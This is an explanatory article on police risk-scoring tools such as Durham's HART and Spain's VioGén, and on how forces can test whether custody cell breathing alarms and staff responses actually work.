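In a University of Cambridge article, the criminologist Geoffrey Barnes uses an example to explain why he built risk-scoring software for Durham Constabulary, a police force in north-east England. At 3 a.m. on a Saturday, a custody officer has to deal with a man caught with drugs, who has no weapon and no record of serious crime. The officer can bail him in the morning or hold him for two days to make sure he reaches court on Monday.

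An officer deciding whether to detain, release or divert a suspect has more time than one responding to a cell alarm. The officer can read the file, let the suspect sleep, hear from the suspect's solicitor and ask an inspector. Durham's software forecast what a suspect would do over the next two years, so the officer might have moved to another job before anyone could check the forecast.

A wrong high-risk score also harms the suspect far more than a false alarm does. It can lead to a longer stay in the cell or a prosecution, and later make it harder to find work. The one-way rule for alarms, under which software may prompt more care but never less, therefore has no equivalent here. A "cautious" decision harms the suspect if the score is wrong, and a lenient one may harm somebody else.

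### How HART produced a forecast

Durham's software was the Harm Assessment Risk Tool (HART). Sheena Urwin, the force's head of criminal justice, described and tested it in her master's thesis, *Algorithmic Forecasting of Offender Dangerousness for Police Custody Officers* (2016). Barnes built HART from the force's records of about 104,000 custody events from 2008 to 2012 and what each person did in the following two years.

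HART consisted of 509 decision trees. Each tree was a chain of questions that ended in a forecast, with questions such as whether the person was under 18 at their first offence. Each tree used a random selection of past cases and a random selection from 34 facts about the suspect, so the trees often gave different forecasts. Most of the 34 facts concerned past offending. The rest included age, sex, postcode and the number of intelligence reports the police held on the person, whatever their quality.

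When officers brought in a suspect, each tree cast one vote. A "high" vote forecast a serious offence, such as murder, wounding, robbery or a sexual offence, within two years. A "moderate" vote forecast only lesser offences in that time, and a "low" vote forecast no offences at all. The label with the most votes became the forecast. In 2013, people in the high group were on average 25 years old and had 32 earlier offences, while those in the low group were on average 34 and had fewer than one earlier offence.

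An officer who saw only the word "low" could not have told how close the vote among HART's trees had been. In one case that Urwin examined, 198 trees voted low, 196 moderate and 115 high, so HART forecast low risk. Police later arrested that person for arson with intent to endanger life and for grievous bodily harm. In another, 454 trees voted low, and police later arrested the person for rape.

A court acquitted the first person arrested, and the police took no further action against the second. Urwin nevertheless counted both as dangerous people whom HART had wrongly rated low-risk. The test therefore measured how well HART predicted arrests, which is not the same as predicting crimes.

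The forecast helped determine who could join Checkpoint, an alternative to prosecution that tried to tackle the causes of offending. According to the Law Gazette, there was no point in offering it to people who would not reoffend, and offering it to someone who went on to rape or murder would be a disaster. Custody officers tended to be cautious when choosing candidates, so the force wanted software to help. People were eligible if HART rated them moderate risk.

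The developers stressed that HART only advised and the custody officer decided. But Fair Trials' *FOI reveals over 12,000 people profiled by flawed Durham police* says that people with a high-risk forecast were not eligible for diversion. If the force applied that rule strictly, an officer who disagreed with a high-risk forecast could do little to override it.

### How 98% and 63% can both be true

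Durham Constabulary regarded a low forecast for someone who went on to commit a serious offence as the worst error, so Barnes set up the model to make fewer of these errors in exchange for more that overestimated risk. Kent, Fazel and colleagues (2026), in *Risk assessment tools in policing contexts*, point out that this was a value judgement. It treated wrongly restricting a harmless person as less bad than wrongly releasing a dangerous one.

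Urwin tested HART on all 14,882 custody events in Durham in 2013, none of which Barnes had used to build it. The table gives her results per 1,000 events, with the correct forecasts in bold.

| HART's forecast | Serious offence followed | Only lesser offences followed | No offence followed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | **63** | 100 | 22 | 185 |
| Moderate | 49 | **325** | 136 | 510 |
| Low | 7 | 58 | **240** | 305 |
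| Total | 119 | 483 | 398 | 1,000 |

HART was right in 628 of the 1,000 cases (62.8%). The 98% figure covers only the 305 low-risk forecasts. Seven of these were followed by a serious offence, which is the worst error HART can make, so about 98% avoided it.

That is better than chance, but by less than it sounds. Serious offences followed only 12% of all custody events, so labelling people low-risk at random would have avoided the worst error 88% of the time. The 98% figure also leaves out the 49 cases in which HART gave a moderate rating to someone who went on to commit a serious offence. HART rated only 53% of those who went on to a serious offence as high-risk, compared with 73% in the data used to build it. Urwin suggests that changes in offending contributed to the fall, as violence and sexual offences were making up a growing share of recorded crime.

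Neither headline figure measures how well HART identified dangerous people. Changing every high forecast to moderate would have raised overall accuracy to about 67% and left the 98% figure unchanged, even though HART would then have identified no dangerous people.

Because HART was designed to be cautious, only about a third of its high-risk forecasts were followed by a serious offence. Of every 1,000 people, 483 went on to commit only lesser offences, and HART rated 100 of them high risk. At that rate, Checkpoint would have turned away about one in five of the people it was meant for.

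Press reports made these figures look better. ITPro's *Durham police look to AI for custody judgements* reported that HART's high-risk predictions were right 88% of the time. That number seems to come from Urwin's results, in which 12% of high-risk forecasts were followed by no offence. The other 88% includes people who committed only a lesser offence, such as theft.

The test used fresh data, but it was not independent, because Urwin worked for the force and Barnes supervised her thesis. Kent, Fazel and colleagues recommend that forces consider an independent evaluation before they start using a tool.

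### Whether officers forecast better

In autumn 2016, Urwin compared HART's forecasts with those of custody officers in 888 cases involving adults. Without seeing HART's forecast, the officers had to predict whether the police would arrest the suspect again within two years, and whether it would be for a serious offence.

The officers and HART agreed in 56% of cases. This is not much better than chance, since they would have agreed in about 45% of cases if each had assigned the same number of each label at random. They disagreed most about which suspects were high-risk. HART gave that rating to 134 suspects and the officers gave it to 57, but only 14 suspects received it from both. The officers rated nearly two-thirds of suspects moderate-risk, and Urwin suggests they did so to avoid a serious mistake in either direction.

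She did not test who was right. Thompson (2022), in *Artificial intelligence 'marginally' better at predicting reoffending*, reports Barnes's preliminary results for people brought into custody between September 2016 and October 2017. HART was right in 53.8% of cases and the officers in 52.2%. Fair Trials, which campaigns for a ban on such tools, compares HART's result to flipping a coin, but with three possible predictions, random guessing would be right only a third of the time. Calling everyone moderate risk would have done nearly as well as HART, since it would have been right in 48% of the 2013 cases.

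Barnes argued that HART did noticeably better than the officers and applied the same rules to everyone. Thompson reports that HART rated 89.8% of the people later detained for a serious offence as high-risk, compared with 81.2% for officers. Those figures are hard to believe as worded, because officers in Urwin's sample rated only 6% of suspects as high-risk. If serious offences were as common as in 2013, officers could have given that rating to at most about half of the people later detained for one, even if every high rating had been correct. The percentages may include people rated moderate.

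The overall scores are also a poor guide to which forecaster was more useful. Officers who avoid the high label get higher accuracy scores, as the relabelling example shows, but they fail to identify dangerous people.

### Postcodes and feedback loops

HART used the first part of a suspect's postcode, which identifies a district. The force also bought neighbourhood profiles from the data company Experian. According to Fair Trials, these profiles had names such as "Asian Heritage" and "Crowded Kaleidoscope", and crudely stereotyped residents, including their jobs, homes and television habits.

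HART's developers told a parliamentary inquiry that a person's postcode had no direct impact on the result, because the software combined it with all the other predictors in thousands of ways. This does not answer the criticism, since two people with the same age and criminal record could still receive different forecasts because of where they lived. The force had no reason to include postcode unless it affected some forecasts.

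The developers acknowledged the danger of a feedback loop. If police respond to forecasts by concentrating on the postcodes with the most high-risk people, they will make more arrests there, and those arrests will go into the data for the next version, which will rate the same areas as even riskier. HART informed decisions about individuals rather than patrols, so this loop depended on the force also using the results to direct its officers. The count of intelligence reports could create a similar loop without any change in patrols, because people the police already watch attract more reports.

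Removing postcodes would not have solved the whole problem. Kent, Fazel and colleagues note that complex models can pick up race through other information even when it is not one of the predictors. Urwin replies to such criticism that human judgement may be no fairer, and that removing a predictor can make the forecasts less accurate. This is a reasonable argument for testing how much accuracy each predictor adds, but a weak one for keeping a predictor whose contribution nobody has measured.

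### Why Durham stopped using HART

Sources disagree about when Durham Constabulary used HART. Barnes's team installed it in 2016, but Kent, Fazel and colleagues say it was used from 2018 to 2021. The start dates may differ partly because officers at first made their own forecasts without seeing HART's. Fair Trials also gives 2021 as the end date, but Thompson reports that the force stopped using it in September 2020.

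Fair Trials obtained figures showing that HART assessed 12,200 people more than 22,000 times and rated them high risk in 3,292 of those assessments. If these forecasts were as accurate as the high-risk ones in Urwin's test, serious offences followed only about 1,100 of them. The force has not released figures on how many people it prosecuted or diverted after an assessment, so nobody outside it can work out how many lost a place on Checkpoint because of a wrong forecast.

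The force explained that constantly refining and refreshing the model to meet ethical and legal requirements took too many resources. The model needed refreshing because, as Urwin found, its accuracy had fallen in the first year after the period covered by the data used to build it. A force that buys a score therefore also has to commit resources to retesting and rebuilding it for as long as officers rely on it.

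### A randomised study of judges in Wisconsin

A risk score affects a suspect only if the person making the decision considers it. Researchers tested this in Dane County, Wisconsin, with the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), which uses a person's age and criminal record to estimate the risk of missing court or being arrested again. At the first court hearing after arrest, a judge decides whether to require cash bail. The judge received the PSA's recommendation in some cases, chosen at random, and not in the others. A consistent difference between the two groups would therefore be due to the recommendation.

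Seeing the recommendation had a small effect on judges' decisions. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024) found that decisions matched the recommendation about 5.6 percentage points more often when judges saw it than when they did not. With the margin of error, the true difference could be from about 2 to 10 points. An earlier analysis of preliminary data, *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020), found little overall effect on decisions or on what arrested people did afterwards.

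This suggests that judges were not simply following the software's recommendations, but it does not show that their own decisions were better. The cases also differ from those in custody suites, because a judge hears from lawyers, while a custody officer may decide alone at night. Even when a judge does not require cash, the person may remain in jail over another case.

*Man and Machine* (Dyevre, 2026), drawing on a wider review, similarly finds that such tools have had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions. Spanish police have had a very different experience.

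### VioGén and the 95% acceptance rate

Spanish police use VioGén to protect victims of domestic violence. Officers ask the woman a series of questions, and the software rates her risk of further abuse. Unlike a high HART score, a high VioGén rating brings help to the person assessed. AlgorithmWatch's *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence* explains that women with the highest ratings receive measures such as an alarm button, while officers occasionally check discreetly on those with the lowest. The rating can also affect the man's freedom, because judges may use it when considering a restraining order.

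Officers can raise the rating if they think the danger is greater, but AlgorithmWatch reports that they kept the automatic result in 95% of cases in a 2014 study. Spanish officials still put the figure at about 95% a decade later, according to *An algorithm told police she was safe then her husband killed her* (2024), a New York Times report in The Star. In an outside audit, *Auditing the use of AI to assess risk. The case of Viogén*, Eticas gives the same figure and argues that the police are in effect leaving the decision to an algorithm.

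Researchers cannot tell from the acceptance rate alone why officers accept the software's ratings. Officers may agree with the software because it is usually right, because raising a rating means extra work and responsibility, or because of automation bias. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would need to compare outcomes for women whose ratings officers raised with outcomes for similar women whose ratings they left unchanged. BBC's *Police algorithm said Lina was at 'medium' risk. Then she was killed* reports that the interior ministry has seldom given academics access to VioGén's data.

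Accepting a rating that is too low can be fatal. The Star reports that at least 247 women had been killed by a current or former partner since 2007 after a VioGén assessment. In a judicial review of 98 of these killings, the software had rated 55 of the women at negligible or low risk. These cases show that a low rating is not a safe reason to stop checking for danger, but they do not measure the system's error rate, because many more women receive low ratings than high ones and police protection may have saved some of those with high ratings. About 14% of the women rated low-risk later reported further harm, as did 8% of those rated negligible.

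*Spain overhauls domestic violence system after criticism* (The Star, 2025) reports that Spain overhauled the system in January 2025 after criticism of its effectiveness. The current version, VioGén 2, works with a new procedure for assessing and managing risk, Protocol 2025. Spain's Ministry of Territorial Policy and Democratic Memory (2025) says that VioGén 2 automatically notifies users and institutions about developments in open cases. The 95% figure comes from the old version, so it does not show how officers treat the new ratings.

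### Whether overrides correct the score or bias it

There is a strong practical case for letting officers override a score. HART used only Durham's own records, so it missed arrests elsewhere. In five of the nine cases that Urwin examined closely, the Police National Computer held warnings, such as for violence or mental health, that HART did not use. In *Algorithmic risk assessment policing models*, Oswald, Grace, Urwin and Barnes (2018) therefore expected that officers would often have information that should outweigh the forecast.

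The case against overrides is that human judgement is less reliable on average. Kent, Fazel and colleagues cite a review of 31 studies in which risk assessment tools were generally more accurate than people judging without them. People's judgements also differ, and their biases can vary with the sex and ethnicity of the person they assess. An officer who often raises the scores of young black men, or lowers those of people who are polite at the desk, could undo any consistency the tool provides.

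A pattern of overrides that looks like bias may correct an error in the score. Research cited by Kent, Fazel and colleagues found that COMPAS, a score widely used in American criminal justice, systematically overestimated women's risk. A judge who regularly lowered women's scores might be sympathetic to women or might have noticed that the scores were too high. The early Dane County analysis found tentative signs that the PSA helped to avoid unnecessarily harsh decisions for women and encouraged stricter ones for men it rated risky. Whether that is fair depends on how these people would have behaved after release, which can't be inferred from the number of overrides.

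A force could learn more by recording the original score, the officer's decision and the reason for any difference, then checking what happened to the suspect. These checks will reveal the mistake when an officer lowers a score and releases someone who then commits a robbery, but not when an officer raises a score and keeps a harmless person locked up. A review of outcomes alone would therefore catch officers who were too lenient more often than those who were too harsh, and could push all officers towards detention.

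*Triage Score* (2026) uses a randomised trial of the PSA in Utah in which the researchers could see all the information judges had when making their decisions. This makes it more plausible to compare a released person with a similar one whose judge required cash bail. In a custody suite, much of what an officer relies on is never recorded, so the same comparison would be weaker unless officers wrote down their reasons at the time.

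Durham's practice of asking officers for their own forecast first is worth copying. It keeps the officer's opinion independent, and if the officer and the software disagree, the force has a reason to review the case before anyone acts. The suspect also needs a way to challenge the result. Oswald and colleagues acknowledge that this is difficult with a model like HART, which had more than 4.2 million decision points. Publishing them all would not tell a solicitor why one client received a high score. Oswald and colleagues also think that forces may need to rule out algorithms altogether for some decisions, including those that affect the right to life or the fundamentals of a fair trial.

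### Scores in police use in 2026

The tools widely used in England and Wales mostly guide decisions outside the custody suite. All 43 forces use the Active Risk Management System (ARMS) to manage registered sex offenders in the community. An officer weighs six risk factors and five protective ones, combines them with a statistical score from Risk Matrix 2000, and sets the person's priority level, which influences how often officers visit their home. Kent, Fazel and colleagues point out that two officers can follow the framework properly and reach different ratings, so it is hard to tell whether a mistake came from the tool or the officer.

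Many forces also use DASH, a set of questions for victims of domestic abuse, stalking and so-called honour-based violence. Its designers meant it to structure a conversation rather than predict anything, but the resulting grade helps determine who gets specialist support. In one study cited by Kent, Fazel and colleagues, officers' predictions based on DASH were little better than chance. Probation staff use OASys, an assessment that combines statistical scores with professional judgement.

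Newer software is harder to track. Researchers led by Northumbria University spent a year looking for AI in the criminal justice system of England and Wales and found 70 tools, 27 of them live, according to Police Professional's *Safeguards can't keep up with AI in policing* (2026). The 70 include transcription and redaction software as well as analysis tools, so not all of them produce risk scores. The researchers also found that human oversight is often nominal, so the legal limits on automated decisions could apply to a decision based on a score.

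PoliceAI, a national centre the government launched in June 2026, has promised a public register of how forces use AI, with a first version due this autumn. Without a complete register, a suspect's solicitor may have to ask the custody officer whether a score played any part in the decision.

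## How to test whether the alarm procedure works

A supplier's specification sheet gives the sensor's accuracy, but a force has to find out for itself how long its officers take to reach a cell at 3 a.m., how often staff clear an alarm from the desk, and whether they still make the visits they made before the sensor was installed. An inspector needs the same figures to judge a custody suite, and a coroner needs them to tell whether an unanswered alarm was a rare lapse or typical of the suite.

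### What to measure

| Measure | How to calculate it | Mistake to avoid |
|---|---|---|
| Time from alarm to cell door | Time from the first alarm until someone is at the cell, reported as the median and the slowest tenth | Leaving out alarms that nobody answered |
| Alarms reset without a visit | Resets with no visit just before or after, divided by all alarms | Treating a tick in a "checked" box as a visit |
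| Alarms that prove real | Alarms about a detainee who needed urgent care, divided by all alarms | Deciding afterwards what counts as real |
| Emergencies that staff found with no alarm | A count, with the sensor's reading at the time | Crediting the sensor with an alarm that came after staff were in the cell |
| Scheduled checks missed since installation | Late or missed visits divided by visits due, compared with the same months a year earlier | Ignoring changes in staffing or in the number of detainees |

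The median is the time within which staff answered half the alarms. A force could have a median of one minute and still leave a tenth of detainees waiting 20 minutes, so it also needs to record how long the slowest tenth of responses took. An average would be worse than either measure because it may not be close to any actual response time. If staff answer nine alarms in one minute each and the tenth in 30, the average is nearly four minutes.

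Emergencies that triggered no alarm are the hardest to count, because the alarm log has no entry for them. A force can find most of them by listing every ambulance call, hospital transfer and use of naloxone, then checking whether an alarm came before each one.

To test whether staff miss fewer checks with the alarm, a force needs to know how many they missed before it was installed. The College of Policing expects forces to have auditable systems for checking that staff keep to observation levels, and to use recorded CCTV to check the timing of visits and rousing. A force that follows this guidance should already have this figure.

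### One month in an invented force

Suppose a force detains 2,000 people in a month and four of them have an emergency in the cell. Four is far more than usual, but it makes the pattern easier to see. The sensor raises an alarm for all four within 45 seconds. It also raises 96 false alarms, so about 95% of the uneventful detentions pass without one, and the supplier's monthly report would look excellent.

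The force then works out how long staff took to reach the cell.

| Time from alarm to cell door | Alarms | Real emergencies among them |
|---|---|---|
| Under 1 minute | 30 | 1 |
| 1 to 2 minutes | 26 | 1 |
| 2 to 4 minutes | 9 | 0 |
| 4 to 10 minutes | 5 | 0 |
| Over 10 minutes | 4 | 1 |
| Nobody came before the next scheduled check | 26 | 1 |

The sensor detected all four emergencies, but someone reached the door within four minutes in only two of them. A more accurate sensor would not have prevented the delays in the other two, because the alarm was raised both times. In one case, somebody reset the alarm at the desk after eight seconds, and a detention officer on a routine visit found the man 19 minutes later. In the other, the handset was on its charger and an officer arrived after 12 minutes.

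A manager could easily miss this. If the monthly figures include only the 74 alarms that staff answered, the median response time is about a minute and a quarter, and the slowest tenth starts at around five minutes. With all 100 alarms included, the median rises only to about a minute and three-quarters, but the slowest tenth are all alarms that nobody answered. Staff left 20 of the 40 alarms between 11 p.m. and 7 a.m. until the next check, compared with 6 of the 60 at other times.

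The scheduled checks are even more worrying. Staff missed or were late for 6% of the roughly 42,000 checks due that month, compared with 3% in the same month before installation. That is about 1,260 more missed or late checks, against 74 extra visits prompted by the alarms. Unless the suites were much busier or more short-staffed than a year earlier, detainees may now be getting less attention than they did without the sensor.

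Even the sensor's score of four out of four is weak evidence that it is reliable, because a sensor that detects only half of all emergencies would still detect four in a row about one time in 16.

### Silent running and night drills

Before relying on a system, a force can run it silently for a while. The system records its alarms but does not send them to custody staff, who work as they did before. This gives the force a count of false alarms in its own cells, with its own fans, blankets and drunk detainees, before staff grow tired of them. A month with 2,000 detentions and 100 alarms would let the force estimate the usual monthly number of alarms to within about 20.

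Silent running is much worse for finding missed emergencies. To be 95% confident that a sensor detects more than 90% of emergencies, a force would need to see it detect 29 out of 29. If there is one emergency for every 2,000 detentions, that takes 58,000 detentions, or more than two and a half years in a force of average size. Silent running also doesn't test how staff respond.

Keeping the alarms silent is an ethical problem if the system detects that a man has stopped breathing and nobody is alerted. One solution is for someone outside the suite to receive the silent alarms and ring the custody desk about any that suggest immediate danger. Another is to test the sensor first in a place where emergencies are more common and trained staff are already watching. *Overdose Detection Among High-Risk Opioid Users Via a Wearable Chest Sensor* (Tas, Lawn and colleagues, 2024) sets out a plan for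 an observational study of this kind in a supervised injecting facility, where people take drugs in front of staff who can treat an overdose. One listed affiliation is a company, PneumoWave. Results from such a place would help to show whether the sensor detects failing breathing, but not whether it does so through a police blanket.

Drills test how staff respond to an alarm. At 3 a.m., without warning the staff on duty, a colleague lies still in a spare cell and an organiser triggers a test alarm. An observer times how long staff take to accept the alarm, reach the door, go in, try to rouse the "detainee" and radio for an ambulance. The organiser has to trigger the alarm by hand because the colleague is still breathing, so the drill does not test the sensor. The organiser must be ready to stop the drill the moment a real detainee needs help.

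Forces will be tempted to hold drills on quiet nights, when staff are easier to spare, but this makes the results look too good. A fairer method is to choose dates and times at random and record every drill the organiser had to call off, along with the number of detainees and staff at the time. If half the planned drills were too dangerous to run because nobody could be spared, that is an important finding about the force's staffing.

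A small number of drills gives only a rough estimate of how often the procedure works. If eight out of ten drills succeed, the force's true success rate could be anywhere between about 44% and 97%. Pooling drills from several suites narrows the range but may hide one bad suite. Drills are better at finding particular faults, such as a handset with no signal in the far corridor, because one failure is enough to reveal them.

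### Log audits and near misses

Comparing the alarm log with CCTV and custody records shows what staff did on real shifts. An auditor takes every alarm from a randomly chosen week, finds the corridor footage, notes when someone reached the cell, and reads what they wrote afterwards. The auditor should also check some randomly chosen hours without alarms to see whether staff made the scheduled visits.

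The alarm system's clock and the CCTV clock have to agree before anyone uses them to measure response times. If the alarm system's clock is 90 seconds ahead, a two-minute response will appear to take 30 seconds. Someone can check the clocks by triggering a test alarm in view of a camera and comparing the two recorded times.

An auditor can use corridor CCTV to confirm that an officer opened the hatch, but needs sound to confirm that the detainee gave a sensible answer. If nobody came, the auditor usually can't tell why from the footage, so somebody has to ask the staff, preferably within a few days.

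A coroner starts with one death and reconstructs how staff responded. In Morgan-Rose Hart's case, the coroner could establish from the log when somebody reset the alarm and on which screen. But one case doesn't show whether the response was typical, so a coroner could also ask for the previous three months of alarm records from the same suite. If staff reset a quarter of those alarms without a visit, the problem isn't limited to one officer.

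Near misses give a force far more cases to learn from than deaths do. They include emergencies that the detainee survived and false alarms that nobody answered. Michele Deitch, who chairs the International Corrections and Prisons Association's network on prison oversight, argues in the association's *Prison Oversight and Human Rights Review* (2026) that a review should ask what made a mistake possible and whether the same conditions could lead to another death. She also warns that an official cause of death should be the start of an inquiry, since a "natural" death may involve delayed treatment or a failure to respond. Nicholas Markham's death was natural, and a force that reviewed only unnatural deaths would have missed that nobody had checked on him in person for hours.

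Near misses can't provide a failure rate if staff choose which ones to report. Learning from deaths is well established in some forces but patchy or absent in others, according to the chair of the Independent Advisory Panel on Deaths in Custody, writing in the IOPC's custody collection.

### The Ashland case and the supplier's count

Jails and suppliers often cite individual rescues as evidence that their systems work. In Ashland County, Ohio, the alarm was real, and the man whose heart rate dropped during alcohol withdrawal was clearly ill, since he went to intensive care. Withdrawal more often makes the heart race, so staff watching for the usual signs might not have expected a slow pulse.

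But his nurse, Cindy Gorcyzca, thought staff would have caught it anyway. They normally check people every hour, according to the Ohio Newsroom report that WYSU carried, so the alarm probably got him help less than an hour sooner. Whether that mattered depends on how fast he was deteriorating, which she did not say. The jail also did not say how many other alarms its staff answered in those first three days.

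Ashland's death figures won't show whether the procedure works either. The jail planned to use three wristbands, according to Ashland Source, a local news outlet, and the Ashland County Sheriff's Office gives its average daily population as 110. Even if all three wristbands are always in use, they cover less than 3% of the people held there. These should be the people at greatest risk, but a rise or fall in deaths across the whole jail would mostly reflect what happened to everyone else.

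4Sight Labs, which makes the wristband, claimed in March 2026 that it had monitored more than 43,000 people and contributed to "more than one hundred early interventions". It describes these as cases in which the system alerted staff to potential safety or welfare concerns, which could include anything from a cardiac arrest to someone needing water.

A count of interventions doesn't show how many deaths the alarm prevented. A jail might have 20 emergencies a year, in which 18 people survive because of ordinary visits. It then buys alarm wristbands, and in 12 of the next 20 emergencies the alarm alerts staff before a visit would have. The jail can report 12 early interventions whether or not staff keep up their visits. If they do, perhaps 19 people now survive, and the 12 interventions have saved one life. If they let their visits slip, perhaps only 17 survive, one fewer than before.

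The claim allows a rough estimate of what share of alarms lead to an intervention. At Rockwall County's rate of one critical alarm per 69 hours, the five million hours of monitoring the company now reports would have produced about 72,000 alarms. Some of those hours came after March, so a fair guess is one claimed intervention for every 400 to 700 alarms. The true share may be higher, because other jails use different thresholds and may not tell the company about every intervention. But unless the company hears about only a small fraction of interventions, most critical alarms do not lead to one.

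A force could make its own count much more useful by asking independent clinicians to review each case. The clinicians would see the readings, the time of the next scheduled visit and the detainee's condition, but not what happened afterwards. They would then judge how much difference the alarm was likely to make.

### Before-and-after evidence

Devon and Cornwall Police called its two-year trial of Oxevision in police cells a success. The evidence in The Post's *High tech cameras in custody cells could save lives* is a survey of custody staff. All those surveyed found the system easy to use, and 95% said it made detainees safer and let staff respond to incidents more quickly. The article doesn't give the number surveyed, any response times or a comparison with other stations. The sergeant who oversaw the trial mentioned anecdotal evidence of less self-harm, but the force had also started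 giving some detainees foam footballs, colouring and jigsaws, and it isn't clear whether she was crediting Oxevision or these activities.

Hertfordshire police had the same difficulty with a much older breathing alarm, which used microwave transmitters in the cell walls and bed. The Independent reported that the alarm had been very successful, and listed it among several measures that had helped to cut deaths in police custody after a record 65 in one year. If those measures started together, the fall in deaths doesn't show which of them worked.

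A fall in deaths after a record year may also be mostly chance. Forces tend to buy safety equipment after a bad year, and a bad year is usually followed by a better one anyway. Deaths in Scottish prisons rose from 40 to 64 in a single year, according to STV News' *Radar device could help tackle growing number of prison deaths, scientists say*. A prison service that installed radar after such a rise would have a good chance of reporting a large fall in deaths even if the radar had no effect.

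The strongest comparison comes from mental health wards. *Non-contact monitoring to support care in acute inpatient mental health* compared two wards that introduced Oxevision, one for women and one for men, with wards that did not, over 24 months. Self-harm in bedrooms fell by 44% relative to the comparison wards. This is much better evidence than a staff survey because the comparison accounts for changes that affected every ward.

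The result still calls for caution because nobody assigned the wards at random, two is a small number of wards, and two of the four authors worked for the supplier. The result concerns bedrooms, so patients could have harmed themselves elsewhere instead. A custody officer can also learn little from it about medical emergencies. Research in this field has been limited and its results mixed, according to *All eyes on the ward*, a National Elf Service commentary on *The use and impact of surveillance-based technology initiatives*, a systematic review by Griffiths, Saunders and colleagues (2024).

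Some of the disagreement is about what kind of study can answer the question. *A service evaluation of passive remote monitoring technology* gathered the views of staff and patients on Oxevision in one high-secure hospital. After critics attacked it, Dewa, Hafferty and colleagues (2026) replied in *A response to “Surveillance is not safety”* that they had reported patients' paranoia and anxiety. Such a study can show that monitoring frightens people, which no alarm log would show, but it can't establish whether fewer of them came to harm.

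There is even less evidence for police cells and prisons. Bosworth, Everett and colleagues (2024), in *Contactless monitoring to prevent self-harm and suicide in custodial settings*, set out a plan for what they described as the first review of such technology in custody. They noted that there was little research on how well it works for acutely unwell people, and that fans and running water add to false alarms in prisons. Their review was designed to map the research, not to estimate how many people the technology saves. No controlled study has yet measured whether a cell alarm reduces deaths in police custody.

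### How large a trial would have to be

A trial could compare suites that have the alarm with suites that don't. Suppose the alarm halves deaths in the cells, and researchers want an 80% chance of detecting this at the usual 5% level of significance. If p₁ is the death rate without the alarm and p₂ the rate with it, each group needs roughly

7.85 × (p₁ + p₂) ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

detentions. At the 2025/26 rate for England and Wales of about one such death for every 59,000 detentions, each group would need about 2.8 million detentions. The two together would take nearly six years of every detention in both countries, and with 47 deaths expected in one group and 24 in the other, a handful of unusual cases could still sway the result. If the alarm prevented only a quarter of the deaths, the trial would take more than 27 years.

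A trial should therefore measure whether help reaches detainees in time, rather than deaths, because emergencies are much more common than deaths. In the earlier invented example, adding a good alarm procedure to punctual visits raised the share of emergencies that got timely help from 30% to 79%. Detecting a difference that large would take about 17 emergencies in each group. At one emergency per 2,000 detentions, the trial would need about 68,000 detentions in total, which three average-sized forces handle in a year.

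The real number would be higher, because people held in the same suite depend on the same staff and can't be treated as separate tests. Researchers would also need CCTV to work out when each emergency began, since suites without a sensor have no alarm to record the time.

A force that can't afford to put sensors in every custody suite at once could make the test easier by drawing lots for the order in which suites get them. The suites still waiting would serve as the comparison, and no suite would have to go without sensors permanently.

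Controlled studies in custody suites are feasible. The University of Sheffield's research on "good" police custody, which was about dignity, included measurements in test suites and comparison suites before and after changes. In one force, staff made little effort to change how they decided which belongings detainees could keep, and in another they had not tried. Researchers running an alarm trial should expect the same problem. If they recorded only which suites had bought the sensor, they would mistake staff's failure to change their practice for a failure of the sensor.

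### Who checks these systems in 2026

HMICFRS, the police inspectorate for England and Wales, inspects custody suites under a programme that Norma Collicott of the inspectorate described in the IOPC's *Learning the Lessons issue 35* (2019). Inspectors can compare CCTV with custody records and could add an unannounced alarm drill to a night visit. Their main limitation is that they spend only a few days in each suite every few years.

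Independent custody visitors come much more often. They are volunteers who make unannounced visits to police stations, talk to detainees and report what they find. The Association of Police and Crime Commissioners' *Preventing Deaths in Police Custody and Suicides Following Release from Custody* (2025) describes their reports as a valuable source for the elected commissioners who hold chief constables to account. Visitors can ask who is carrying the alarm handset, or notice that the screen shows no reading for a cell, without any technical training.

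Visitors may examine custody records, but the College of Policing does not allow staff to show them medical notes. If a force stored its alarm history with the medical notes, visitors might not be able to see whether anyone had answered an alarm. The force could avoid this by recording the time of each alarm and response in the custody record and keeping the pulse and breathing readings separate.

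Forces must refer deaths in custody to the IOPC, so it becomes involved after the worst outcomes. It can obtain the alarm log for one case, but it won't see the hundreds of alarms that staff ignored without consequence.

PoliceAI, launched on 10 June, is meant to act earlier. It has £75 million over three years, according to Science and Technology in Policing's *Launch of PoliceAI* (2026). The College of Policing's *National innovation landscape* describes a PoliceAI laboratory to build, test and assure AI tools before forces use them. The government has also promised independent tests of models for accuracy and bias, in *PoliceAI to speed up investigations and fight crime*. For a cell alarm, those tests would cover the sensor and its software. The system in the invented month above would have passed them, but two of the four people in danger would still have waited more than ten minutes.

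A study led by Northumbria University, which mapped 70 AI tools in criminal justice, supports testing more than accuracy. The university warns that people may stop checking a tool that is nearly always right. The danger grows when one system feeds another, as it would if a breathing sensor passed its alarms to software that chose which officer to send. The study's 26 recommendations include independent national evaluation of AI tools beyond facial recognition. But most of the activity the researchers found was in community policing, intelligence and investigation, so cell sensors could easily be a low priority.

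Andy Marsh, who heads the College of Policing, wants PoliceAI to evaluate tools rigorously and then "spread them like wildfire through policing", according to *England and Wales* by the civil liberties group Statewatch. Statewatch also quotes William Webster, who oversees police use of biometrics and surveillance, as saying that forces acquire technology without fully understanding what it can do. His office found no evidence that forces follow the national model for deciding what to buy.

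PoliceAI's public register may not fill the gap. Statewatch points out that forces could leave out information exempt from freedom of information law, including on commercial grounds, and that the government "expects" chief constables to complete the register but does not appear to require it. A force might also class a breathing sensor as health equipment and leave it off the register. Custody visitors could still ask for its response times.
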